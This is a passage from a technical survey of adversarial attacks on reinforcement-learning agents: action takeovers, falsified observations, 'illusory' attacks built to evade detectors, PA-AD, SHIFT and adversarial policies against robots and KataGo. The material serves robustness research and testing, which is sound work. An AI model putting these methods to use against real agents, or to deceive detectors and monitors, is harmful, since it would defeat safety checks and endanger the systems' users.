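Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) min_δ E_a′[ Q(s′, a′ + δ) ]

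where E_a′ is the average over the actions a′ that π may take in s′. They prove that repeating this update gives the value of π under its strongest attacker, and that alternating it with improvements to the policy leads to the most robust policy.

In practice they find δ by gradient descent on the critic's estimate. This can miss the true worst case, and the estimated values may then be too high. They also train the policy on a weighted sum of its ordinary and worst-case performance. When these two objectives conflict, one version of the method removes the conflicting part of each update. The weighting protects performance when there is no attack, but the resulting policy no longer maximises the worst-case return analysed in the theorems.

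The order of moves also changes between the theory and one of the implementations. In the equation above, the attacker must choose a single δ for all the actions that the agent might draw. When Nie and colleagues improve a randomised policy with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, they compute the worst δ for each sampled action, as if the attacker could see it. In the squared-reward example, this lowers what the agent can secure from 1/4 to 0, so this training does not reward the agent for being unpredictable. Their version for deterministic policies avoids the mismatch, but those policies cannot randomise. They report improved robustness to several kinds of action attack on a range of control tasks.

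*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some attacks make a task unsolvable even for a policy that is optimal against them, which leaves the agent nothing to learn. A fixed attack strength risks this, and the pole-balancing failure may be an example. The paper instead adjusts the attack's strength to an estimate of how critical the current state is, so that the agent can still succeed from any situation. Policies trained this way were robust to a wide range of attack strengths, kept their performance without attacks, and outperformed policies trained at a fixed or randomly chosen strength.

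Such training weakens worst-case guarantees, because a real attacker has no reason to hold back in critical states. If the training attacker seldom took over beside the drop, the agent would have less incentive to avoid the short route, and an attacker that struck there could do more damage than expected from training.

### Comparison with minimax-Q

The table compares Q(κ) with Littman's simultaneous-move version of minimax-Q. A is the agent's action set and O the opponent's.

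| | Minimax-Q | Q(κ) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker chooses | Its own action o, from O | The agent's action, from A |
| When the attacker acts | At every step | With probability κ at each step |
| Value of a state | max_π min_o Σ_a π(a\|s) Q(s,a,o) | (1 − κ) max_a Q(s,a) + κ min_a Q(s,a) |
| Entries per state | One for each pair of actions | One for each of the agent's actions |
| Work per update | A linear program | Finding the largest and smallest entries |
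| Training data | Every pair of actions in every state, with the opponent's action visible | Every action of the agent in every state; no attacks |
| What the designer must assume | That the training opponent has all the actions a real one would have | κ and the attacker's aim |
| If the attacker sees the agent's action first | The value may fall | The value stays the same |
| Optimal policy | May have to randomise | Can always be deterministic |
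| Main defence | Being unpredictable, where the opponent could exploit a fixed choice | Avoiding states where a bad action is costly |

Using Q(κ) against an opponent with its own actions can produce a false sense of security. In the two-door example, an agent that trains against a guard who picks doors at random learns that left and right are equally good. The maximum and minimum action values are then the same, so κ has no effect, and the agent may settle on always trying the left door.

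Minimax-Q converges to the right values against takeovers because the takeover game is a zero-sum Markov game. However, it uses a much larger table than necessary, and it solves linear programs when a single maximum and minimum would always give the same answer. It also needs an attacker present during training, and the agent has to see which action the attacker would have taken even on steps when the agent stayed in control.

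## Attackers that falsify the agent's observations

An attacker can make a delivery robot drive into a wall without touching its motors, by falsifying its observations so that it follows its policy for a different corridor. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) to model such attacks. An SA-MDP extends an ordinary MDP with a set B(s), for each state s, of states that the attacker may show the agent. The attacker sees s and shows the agent a state ŝ from B(s). The agent draws its action a from π(·|ŝ), but the reward and the next state still depend on the true state s and the action a.

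B(s) usually contains states similar to s, such as positions within a satellite receiver's margin of error. The model therefore also suits a designer who wants the robot to cope with the worst possible sensor error, even if they don't expect an attacker.

The agent can't see the true state directly in either an SA-MDP or a partially observable MDP. In a partially observable MDP, each state produces observations with fixed probabilities, whereas in an SA-MDP an attacker chooses the observations and can study the agent's policy first.

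### The worst attacker for a fixed policy

Suppose the designer has fixed a memoryless policy π, one that looks only at the current observation. The attacker then faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the states it can show. With V and Q as the values of π under the worst attacker, Zhang and colleagues' recursion is

V(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

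The false state ŝ determines the probability that the agent takes each action, but the value of that action depends on the true state s. Repeated updates converge to V for the same reason as in value iteration. The attacker always has an optimal rule that is deterministic and memoryless. The minimum is easy to compute when B(s) is small, but when B(s) contains millions of slightly altered images, attackers have to search for a damaging one, usually by following the gradients of a neural network.

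An attacker that falsifies observations can only trigger actions that the policy would take at some permitted observation. Suppose a robot stands beside a drop, where turning left has a Q-value of −3, going straight −6 and turning right −100. Its policy turns left here, goes straight at the neighbouring positions and turns right only at a junction in another wing. If the attacker can show the robot only neighbouring positions, the worst action it can cause at this step is going straight, with a value of −6. If it can also show the distant junction, it can make the robot turn right and go over the edge. An attacker that controls the robot's actions directly could make it turn right in both cases.

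An attacker that falsifies observations never does more harm than one that chooses every action (the takeover attacker with κ = 1). The sum over actions in the recursion is a weighted average of Q-values, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them, and the same inequality carries over from each step to the one before.

At the other extreme, a policy with the same action probabilities at every observation in B(s) gives the attacker nothing to work with in state s. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two extremes. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a state and at any observation permitted there, and let R_max be the largest absolute reward. The attack then lowers the value of any state by at most

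2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max D

They use this bound to justify a training penalty on policies whose actions change a lot when the observation changes a little. The bound is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it multiplies D by 182, but no policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 5.5 per cent.

### One observation for several true states

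Finding the best policy is harder in an SA-MDP than in games where the opponent has its own actions or the attacker overrides the agent's. In those games the agent sees the true state and can choose its action, or its mixture of actions, separately for each state. In an SA-MDP, the probabilities π(·|ŝ) appear in the Bellman equation of every state that the attacker can disguise as ŝ. The right action in one of these states may be wrong in another, so changing π(·|ŝ) to help in one state can do harm in another.

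Zhang and colleagues show how serious this can be in an example with three states and two actions. The agent can stay in its current state or move to the next one, from S1 to S2, S2 to S3, or S3 back to S1. The rewards are as follows.

| True state | Reward for staying | Reward for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 1 |
| S2 | 1 | 0 |
| S3 | 1 | 0 |

The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100 after discounting. Without an attacker, the agent should leave S1 and stay in S2 or S3, which earns 100 from any starting state. But this attacker can make any state look like any other. It shows S2 when the agent is in S1, so the agent stays, and S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3, so the agent leaves and never earns any reward.

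The table gives the return of several memoryless policies against the worst-case attacker. Zhang and colleagues compare the first four. The policy in the last row, which chooses between two actions with unequal probabilities, gets a higher return from every starting state than the policy that chooses between them with equal probabilities.

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
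| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.98 | 52.4 | 77.9 | 67.7 |

All but the first ignore the observation. Six of the eight deterministic policies choose different actions for different observations. Each of these six earns 0 from every state, because the attacker can always cause the wrong action by falsifying the observation.

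No memoryless policy is best from every starting state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, as "always stay" does, so it would have to stay at every observation the attacker can show there, including S1. But then it would also stay when it really is in S1 and earn 0, whereas the fair coin earns 50. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is always best from every starting state, so a designer never has to choose between starting states.

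### Policies with memory

An agent that remembers past observations and actions can check whether a new observation is consistent with them. For example, a robot that sees itself in the east wing one second after seeing itself in the west wing can conclude that at least one of the observations was false. Zhang and colleagues suggested that history-dependent policies might help against these attacks, but left the question to later work.

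Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, answered the question with the same three states. Suppose a policy with memory were best from every starting state. It would have to earn at least 50 from S1, as the fair coin does, and 100 from S2 and S3. If the agent starts in S1 and the attacker always shows the true state, the agent sees S1 for as long as it stays there. To earn anything, it must at some point leave with positive probability, say after seeing S1 for the tenth time.

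If the agent starts in S3 instead, the attacker can show it S1 every time. The agent has the same history as before, so it stays nine times and then moves on with positive probability. Moving on from S3 forfeits a reward, so the agent's return falls below 100. Therefore no such policy exists, with or without memory.

This result rules out a policy that is best from every starting state, but memory still helps a lot in this example. An agent that knows it starts in S1 can get a return of 100 by moving on once and then staying forever, whatever it observes. If it does not know where it started, it can draw 0, 1 or 2 at random, move on that many times and then stay. This guarantees a return of about 66.3 from each of the three states, compared with 50 for the fair coin. A memoryless policy cannot follow either plan because it cannot count its moves.

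Kaplowitz and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears once the designer specifies the probability of each starting state. With finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and players who forget nothing, the game then has a Nash equilibrium, and the agent's equilibrium policies are exactly those that maximise its worst-case return. If the three starting states above are equally likely, the value of the game is 66.7. The agent can guarantee this average return by always staying, which earns 0 from one starting state and 100 from each of the other two. The attacker can prevent the agent from averaging more by always showing S1, which gives the agent no information about the true state.

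A robustness claim about an observation attack must therefore specify a starting distribution as well as a feasible set. A policy that is optimal for a robot that always starts at its charging station may perform poorly if the robot starts in a random corridor.

### Splitting each step in two

To compute these equilibria, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, a zero-sum Markov game in which one player sees the true state and the other sees only observations. Karel Horák and colleagues published a solver for such games in 2023, but it requires both players to move at the same time, whereas in an SA-MDP the attacker moves first and the agent responds to the observation it receives.

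The conversion replaces each time step with two half-steps and gives one player nothing to decide in each:

1. The game is in state s. The attacker picks ŝ from B(s), while the agent has only a dummy action. The game moves to a copy of s, and the agent observes ŝ.
2. The game is in the copy of s. The agent picks its real action a, while the attacker has only a dummy action. The agent earns its reward, and the game moves to s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The agent receives a blank signal that tells it only that a new step has begun.

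Two half-steps must discount rewards as much as one original step did, so each half-step has a discount factor of √γ. Rewards arrive half a step late, so the conversion divides them by √γ to cancel the extra discount. With γ = 0.81, for example, each half-step has a discount factor of 0.9. The conversion divides a reward at the end of the first full step by 0.9, because it would otherwise count for only 0.9 of its value.

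Every strategy in the original game corresponds to exactly one strategy in the converted game, with the same expected return, so a solution of either game is also a solution of the other.

The solver works with beliefs, which give the probability of each true state given what the agent has seen and done and how the attacker plays. For each belief it visits, the solver computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of the game. It keeps exploring the continuations that contribute most to the gap between the bounds, and stops when the bounds at the initial belief differ by at most a chosen ε. The resulting strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. The agent's strategy earns at least the lower bound against any attacker within the model, and the agent can follow it using only its own past actions and observations.

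### A game in which memory helps the attacker

Kaplowitz and colleagues tested the method on a game small enough to solve by hand. The agent starts in s0, where the attacker must report the true state, and chooses between two useful actions. Action A leads to s2 or s3 and action B leads to s1 or s2, with equal probability in each case. The attacker then reports a state, the agent chooses A, B or C, and the game ends.

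| True state | What the attacker may report | Best final action | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | s1 or s2 | A, which pays 0 | B loses 2 |
| s2 | s2 or s3 | B, which pays 2 | A or C loses 1 |
| s3 | s3 or s1 | C, which pays 0 | A or B loses 2 |

If the attacker remembers the agent's first action, it can make its reports useless to the agent. After A, it always reports s3, which it may do in both s2 and s3. After B, it always reports s2. In either case the agent's best reply is to play B, which wins or loses 2 with equal probability. The agent can guarantee this average of 0 by ignoring the reports, so the value of the game is 0.

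To hide the truth in s2, an attacker should report s3 if the agent began with A and s2 if the agent began with B, but a memoryless attacker must use the same rule in both cases. Its best rule is to report s2 in s1, s3 in s3, and either one with equal probability in s2. After A, the agent sees s2 a quarter of the time, knows the report is true and wins 2. Otherwise it sees s3, which is false a third of the time, and its best action is C, which yields an average of −1/3. Its expected payoff is ¼ × 2 − ¾ × ⅓ = 0.25. Beginning with B gives the same result.

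Kaplowitz and colleagues report a value of 0.25 when both sides are memoryless and 0 when both have memory. Their solver computed the 0 to within about 10⁻⁸. The 0.25 needs qualification, because it is the lowest payoff to which a memoryless attacker can limit an agent that best responds to the attacker's rule. An agent with memory can secure 0.25 against every memoryless attacker by flipping a coin between A and B and remembering the result. After A, it plays B if it sees s2 and C otherwise. After B, it plays B if it sees s3 and A otherwise.

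A memoryless agent cannot do this, since it must respond to a report of s3 the same way whatever it did before. If it commits to its policy first, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP and can do no better with memory, so the agent can guarantee itself at most 0. The memoryless policy the solver returned begins with A and then treats every report as true. It earns 0.25 against the attacker the solver computed with it, but −1.5 against one that always reports s3 as s1 and s2 as s3. The order of commitment can therefore change the value when policies are memoryless, which cannot happen in a finite zero-sum game where both players remember everything.

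### A game in which memory helps the agent

The larger test used the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent made 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames. At first the attack had no effect, because the game always began the same way and the agent could follow a fixed plan without looking at the screen. Kaplowitz and colleagues therefore let the game run for a random time before giving the agent control, and chose two of the resulting starting screens that the attacker could substitute for each other. The attacker could replace a screen with any other whose pixels differed by about 2.7 grey levels on average.

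| Setting in Freeway | Agent's expected return |
|---|---|
| No attacker | 0.857 |
| Attacker and agent both have memory | 0.817 |
| Attacker and agent both memoryless | 0.759 |

The attack lowers the agent's payoff by about 0.098 when neither side has memory and by 0.040 when both do, so memory removes more than half of the damage. Kaplowitz and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to detect manipulation from earlier observations. The solver bounded the payoff with memory, 0.817, between 0.8166 and 0.8169, but the memoryless figure is only approximate, so we can be more confident that memory helps the agent than about how much it helps.

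Memory cannot hurt a player if the other player's options stay the same, because the player can always ignore what it remembers. When both the agent and the attacker gain memory, either may benefit more. Memory helps the agent if the environment changes predictably, since a false observation then tends to conflict with earlier ones, and it helps the attacker if the best false observation depends on what the agent has done or already believes. The SA-MDP's definition alone doesn't determine which effect will be stronger. Testing a memoryless policy against a memoryless attacker gives a valid worst case for that policy, but it doesn't show how well an agent with memory could do.

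The number of possible histories limits the method. On randomly generated games with four actions, solving took about 1.5 seconds for six steps, 52 seconds for eight and 2,200 seconds for ten. The ten-step game had 3.1 million states and needed 8.6 gigabytes of memory. If the time grew by a similar factor again, twelve steps would take about a day. The Freeway test took only 2 seconds because Kaplowitz and colleagues could merge screens that lead to the same future rewards, leaving few distinct situations.

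Even that test covered only 360 frames, about six seconds of play at 60 frames per second, so the method is far from handling tasks as long as a robot's working day. A discount factor close to 1, which long tasks require, also weakens the guarantee that the solver stops in a reasonable time, although in practice it stopped much sooner than guaranteed. Kaplowitz and colleagues note that approximate solvers could handle larger games after the same conversion, but without the guaranteed bounds. Most designers of larger systems instead alternate between training an agent and training an attacker.

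### Attacks that an agent cannot detect

An agent with memory can check for an attack by comparing its observations with those it would expect without interference. An attacker restricted to the feasible set B(s) can still fail this check, because each false observation may be close to the true one while the sequence as a whole is impossible, as when a pole appears to swing against gravity. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) therefore limits how detectable the whole sequence may be.

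Let P₀ be the distribution of the agent's observations and actions over an episode without an attack, and P_ν the distribution under attacker ν. An ε-illusory attack lowers the agent's return as far as possible subject to

KL(P₀ ‖ P_ν) ≤ ε

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best statistical test adds up, over the sequence, how much more likely each observation is without an attack than with one. The divergence limits how well any such test can work. At ε = 0 the two distributions are identical, and the agent can do no better than guess. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack. With a positive ε, evidence still accumulates over many episodes, so an agent that runs for long enough may discover the attack.

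To keep its false observations consistent, the attacker has to remember what it has shown the agent and how the agent responded. A perfect attack can begin by drawing a false starting state and then simulating what would have followed from it. For example, an attacker could show a robot balancing a pole a mirror image, in which the pole leans left when the real one leans right. If the attacker then simulates the motion of this imaginary pole, the robot sees its actions working while the real pole falls over. The robot would notice the attack if it saw its true rewards. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that it works out its rewards from what it observes, so the attacker can falsify the rewards as well.

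An attacker that falsifies observations needs some randomness to avoid detection. If the starting state is known and nothing in the environment is random, the agent can predict every observation exactly and so detect any false one.

Franzmeyer and colleagues use a one-step task to illustrate how staying hidden limits an attacker. The task starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3, and each state has a different correct action. Without an attack, the agent's expected return is 1. An attacker that always shows the wrong state lowers it to 0, but the agent then sees state 1 two-thirds of the time. Over 30 episodes, it would see state 1 about 20 times when it expected about 10.

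The attacker can keep the observed state frequencies correct by always lying in state 1 and lying half the time in state 2. The agent then sees state 1 with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, as it would without the attack. Its return is 1/6, so the attacker gives up one-sixth of the damage to be undetectable.

### Whether staying hidden matters

The trade-off can be well worth making if detection stops the attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested this on four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole and making a one-legged robot hop. They gave each agent a detector trained on episodes without attacks and set it to raise a false alarm in 3 per cent of cases. When the detector flagged an episode, they counted the attacker's damage as zero.

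The detector caught conventional observation attacks nearly every time, so their damage fell to almost nothing once adjusted for detection. It rarely caught ε-illusory attacks, which did less damage than the conventional ones before this adjustment but the most after it. All the agents had learned without attacks and kept their policies fixed. Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned ε to the sensitivity of this detector. A better detector, or one the attacker had not prepared for, might catch more of the ε-illusory attacks.

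They also showed ten people videos of two of the tasks and asked whether the system behaved as it had in an introductory video. The participants usually noticed the conventional attacks, but they were about as likely to accept a video of an ε-illusory attack as a video with no attack. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

Hardening the policy gave only limited protection when the attacker could make large changes to the observations. One defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the observations so that small changes matter less. It improved performance by an average of 61 per cent against small changes, but by only 15 per cent when the attacker's limit was four times as large.

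An agent can prepare for an attack that it cannot detect. The returns in the one-step task are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right action in state 1, 1/2 for the right action in state 2 and 0 for a mistake. An agent that ignores its sensor and always acts as if it were in state 1 then has an expected return of 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, whatever the attacker shows it, compared with 1/6 for an agent that trusts its sensor under the illusory attack. When there is no attacker, ignoring the sensor lowers the expected return by 1/3.

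The attacker can also hold every agent to 2/3 by showing state 1 at random a third of the time, regardless of the true state. The observations then have the right frequencies but carry no information. So in this task, staying undetectable weakens the attack only against an agent that trusts its sensor, because the best attack against an agent that already expects the worst is undetectable anyway.

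The agent in an SA-MDP equilibrium also assumes it is under attack, so detecting the attack does not by itself change what it should do. Information about the true state does help, and an attacker's inconsistencies may provide it. Detection becomes useful in itself if the designer adds features to the game, such as a chance that no attacker is present or an action that stops the robot and calls a technician. Nobody has yet worked out the equilibria of the game in *Illusory Attacks*. Franzmeyer and colleagues leave them to future work because an attacker with unlimited memory can give the agent a decision problem with infinitely many states, and finding the best policy is then intractable even if the agent knows the attacker's rule.

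## Computing the strongest attack on a fixed policy

The robustness of a policy π is min_μ J(π,μ), its expected return against the most harmful attacker μ. To measure it, a tester holds π fixed and searches for that attacker. With π fixed, the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP, as it was for the challengers in Littman's soccer experiment.

For an opponent with its own actions o, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, build the agent's policy into the transition probabilities:

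P_π(s′|s,o) = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s′|s,a,o)

They consider a frozen policy realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop training it, so that it cannot develop new faults.

Any attack the tester finds gives an upper bound on the policy's robustness, because the strongest attack does at least that much harm. If the search finds no attack, the policy may be robust or the search may be poor, so the result gives no lower bound.

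### The attacker's decision process

McMahan and colleagues construct one MDP that covers all four attack channels. They call it a meta-MDP because its environment contains both the real environment and the agent. Each time step of the real environment becomes four smaller steps, and the attacker's state records what has happened so far within the current time step.

| Attacker's state | Attacker's choice | What happens next |
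|---|---|---|
| s | A state s† from B(s) | The environment generates an observation o from s† |
| (s,o) | An observation o† from B(s,o) | The agent draws an action a from π(·\|o†) |
| (s,o,a) | An action a† from B(s,o,a) | The environment generates a reward r from s and a† |
| (s,o,a,r) | A reward r† from B(s,o,a,r) | The attacker earns g(s,a,r†), and the environment moves to s′ |

After each choice, the altered item replaces the original. The s in the second row, for example, is the state after any tampering.

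The attacker earns a reward only on the last of the four small steps. McMahan and colleagues discount each small step by the fourth root of γ, so that four small steps discount as much as one real step, just as Kaplowitz and colleagues use √γ for half-steps. With γ = 0.9, the fourth root is about 0.974. The first reward arrives three small steps after the start, which multiplies the attacker's whole return by about 0.924. This factor is the same for every attack, so it doesn't affect which is best.

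If the original problem has 100 states, 100 observations, five actions and three possible rewards, there are at most 100, 10,000, 50,000 and 150,000 states of the four kinds, or 210,100 in all. This total is polynomial in the size of the original problem, and it does not grow with episode length because the attacker can forget the details of each time step once the next begins.

The count assumes that rewards take finitely many values and that the agent's policy is memoryless. If a reward could be any real number, there would be infinitely many states of the fourth kind, although an attacker that cannot alter rewards can leave them out. Against an agent with memory, the attacker must track as much history as the policy uses. The size of the process is then still polynomial in the size of the policy written as a table, but that table can be very large. With 100 observations and five actions,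 there are 125 million possible histories of three steps.

McMahan and colleagues' four small steps also separate the agent's response from the environment's response, which the SA-MDP recursion combines in a single step by multiplying π by P. If both responses are linear in some set of features, the attacker's process is linear too, and existing algorithms for linear MDPs can solve it.

### Planning the attack or learning it

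An attacker that knows the agent's policy and the environment's probabilities and rewards can write down the whole decision process and solve it in polynomial time with value iteration or a similar method.

An attacker that knows none of this can still learn its best attack by interaction, and McMahan and colleagues show that this also takes a polynomial number of samples. The attacker must see each state, observation, action and reward as it arises, be free to alter whatever its channel allows, and face the same policy repeatedly. If the agent keeps learning between episodes, the attacker's environment changes and the guarantee no longer applies.

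Testers usually own the agent, so they have its weights and a simulator, and can repeat the attack as many times as their budget allows. They should use all of these even if a real attacker would have less, because they want to find the agent's minimum return over all attackers rather than predict what a particular attacker will achieve.

These guarantees concern tables. Testers who rely on neural networks and shortcuts lose the assurance that the attack they find is the strongest.

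### Attacks that look one step ahead

A common shortcut is the greedy minimum-Q attack. An attacker that falsifies observations shows the agent

ŝ = argmin_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Q_π(s,a)

where Q_π(s,a) is the agent's Q-value in the absence of attacks. The attacker thus does as much harm as it can now, on the assumption that it will leave the agent alone afterwards.

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction, and an attacker can make it take any action by showing it a false image. The left corridor leads to the customer. The corridor straight ahead is a dead end, and someone has to fetch the robot if it goes there. The right corridor also leads to the customer but passes a stairwell, which the robot normally steers around. The other two corridors have no such hazard, and there is no discounting.

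| Action at the junction | Return if attacks stop | Return if attacks continue |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 4 | 4 |
| Right | 9 | −100 |

The greedy attacker compares returns of 10, 4 and 9, and sends the robot straight ahead, which reduces its return to 4. The best attacker sends it right, which does the robot almost no harm at first, and then steers it down the stairs for a return of −100.

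The greedy attack is the first round of policy iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs that alternates between computing the values of the current policy and improving the policy by looking one step ahead. The first round starts from an attacker that does nothing. For the second, the tester recomputes the Q-values with the greedy attacker present. If the robot went right, that attacker would steer it down the stairs, so going right is now worth −100, and the second round finds the best attack. With exact Q-values, each round does at least as much harm as the one before. Stopping after one round therefore gives the tester a real attack that isn't necessarily strong.

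Other one-step attacks ignore values, so they don't account for how harmful the resulting action would be. One makes the agent's preferred action as unlikely as possible. Another, maximal action difference, moves the agent's action probabilities as far as possible from what they would have been without the attack.

### Choosing the action before the observation

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues followed their work on the SA-MDP with SA-RL, which trains a neural network to produce the false observations and rewards it for lowering the agent's return over the whole episode. The network would eventually learn to use the stairwell. But each of its actions is an entire observation, which for an Atari screen reduced to 84 by 84 pixels means setting 7,056 values.

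Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, noticed that these pixels matter only through their effect on the agent's action probabilities, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. Their attack, PA-AD, divides each step between two components:

1. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, sees the true state and picks a direction in the space of action probabilities. For the robot, this might be "less left, more right".
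2. The actor, an optimisation routine that learns nothing, searches B(s) for the observation that moves the agent's probabilities as far as possible in that direction.
3. The agent acts on the false observation, and the director receives the negative of the agent's reward.

If the agent's policy is deterministic, the director names an action and the actor looks for an observation that triggers it.

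The expected Q-value in a state is a linear function of the action probabilities, so if a small change in some direction lowers it, a larger change in that direction lowers it further. Moving the probabilities as far as possible therefore doesn't weaken the attack. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director, paired with an actor that solves its search exactly, produces an optimal attack. In practice, the actor's search is approximate and requires access to the agent's network.

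The table gives average returns for three Atari games and three simulated robots. For the robots, the greedy attack uses a Q-function trained for the attack.

| Task | No attack | Greedy minimum-Q | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Boxing | 96 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
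| Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

In Pong, PA-AD drove the agent to the lowest possible score. SA-RL also optimises over the whole episode and had the same number of training steps, but it barely affected the agent. A tester who ran only SA-RL might have concluded that the agent was robust.

The Pong attack could change each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a twentieth of one grey level in an ordinary image file, so the attacker would have to alter the numbers as they enter the network. The result is better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of what someone could do by tampering with the picture.

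Sun and colleagues also attacked agents that other researchers had trained to be robust. On Ant, one such agent earned a reward of 3,765 under SA-RL, previously the strongest attack, and 220 under PA-AD with the same limit on changes. Another earned 2,511 under SA-RL and −1,296 under PA-AD.

SA-RL is sometimes a stronger attack than PA-AD. Sun and colleagues' own Hopper agent, trained against PA-AD, earned a return of 2,521 under that attack but only 1,529 under SA-RL. The lower figure is the better estimate of its robustness. Sun and colleagues rank agents by their average return across several attacks, but adding weak attacks can raise that average.

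### Joint attacks and realistic false images

An attacker who can use two channels can do at least as much harm as one limited to either alone. *SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) attacks teams of agents by altering first their observations and then their chosen actions. Both phases follow gradients that lower the Q-value estimated by the agents' critic network and move the actions away from the original ones. The attack is greedy, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a chance to lure the agents into a trap.

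In a simulated chase with three predators and one prey, the best-trained team earned 194.66 without an attack and 175.38 when SAJA attacked all three predators, a drop of 9.9 per cent. This was SAJA's largest effect on any undefended team. In 10 of 12 settings, SAJA did more harm than either its observation phase or its action phase alone.

Random noise in both channels, however, lowered the same team's reward to 177.22. Rewards varied between episodes with a standard deviation of about 90, so even over 2,500 episodes the difference of 2 between the attack and noise could easily be chance. Because the attack hardly improved on noise, its result is weak evidence that other attacks couldn't do much more harm.

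One likely weakness of SAJA is that it evaluates the critic at the false state, Q(ŝ,a), whereas the harm depends on the value at the true state, Q(s,a). The search can therefore settle on an observation that has a low Q-value but triggers a harmless action. In 10 of 15 settings tested on defended teams, an attack that followed almost only the Q-value did less harm than one that almost ignored it.

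*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, an attack that changes what the image depicts. Most earlier attacks limit how much each pixel can change, and even fairly large changes of this kind don't move a pedestrian in the image. SHIFT uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by gradually removing noise, trained on ordinary recordings of the environment. During an attack, gradients steer the generated image towards one that makes the agent choose an action with a low Q-value in the true state. A second network keeps the image realistic.

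One version, SHIFT-O, bases each image on what really happened and might remove a pedestrian from a crossing. The other, SHIFT-I, continues the false sequence of images it has shown the agent, in which the car may already have passed the crossing. SHIFT-I resembles an illusory attack but works with images.

The hardest defences to break had been those that use a diffusion model to reconstruct the true image. In Freeway, where an undefended agent scores about 34 without an attack, an agent with one such defence scored 29.0 under PA-AD with a high pixel limit, 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I. In Pong, SHIFT-I reduced the score of every agent tested to −21 or almost −21.

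SHIFT shows that robustness to small pixel changes offers little protection against an attacker who can replace the whole image. It does not disprove a claim of such robustness, because its images lie outside the feasible set that the claim covers.

The Freeway results also show that the number of changed actions is a poor measure of harm. Rotating the image by one degree changed 26.9 per cent of the defended agent's actions and left it with a score of 27.2, while SHIFT-O changed only 22.8 per cent and left it with a score of 21.8.

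### Opponents that only move their own bodies

Some attackers cannot directly change the agent's inputs or outputs. A pedestrian, for example, affects a self-driving car's camera image only by where she stands and how she moves. Gleave and colleagues use the term "adversarial policy" for an opponent trained to exploit a particular agent through its own behavior.

Other researchers had trained the victim agents to compete in simulated robot contests, using 680 to 1,360 million steps of play against earlier versions of their opponents. Each attacker trained against one frozen victim for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the number used to train the victim. The attacker observed the physical state of the game and received a reward only at the end of each contest.

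In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47 per cent of the time, while the attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86 per cent. The attacker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over or failed to reach the line.

To test whether the attacker was winning by physically obstructing the runner, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker's position from the runner's network. The runner then won 99 per cent of contests against the attacker, though it did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78 per cent. The attacker had therefore been winning mainly by affecting what the runner saw. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of these contests, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough.

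The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where an attacker that falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, and one agent fell over while trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of contests. The attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of contests against the other two agents, less often than ordinary opponents did.

### Superhuman Go programs

These robots were not especially good at their sports, which might explain why they were vulnerable. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and its strength depends on the number of search steps, called visits, it makes per move. With 4,096 visits, it is much stronger than the best human players.

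The attacker trained in games against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it had to query the network but not read its weights. An untrained attacker would have lost every game to the full program, so training started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions and deeper search as the attacker improved.

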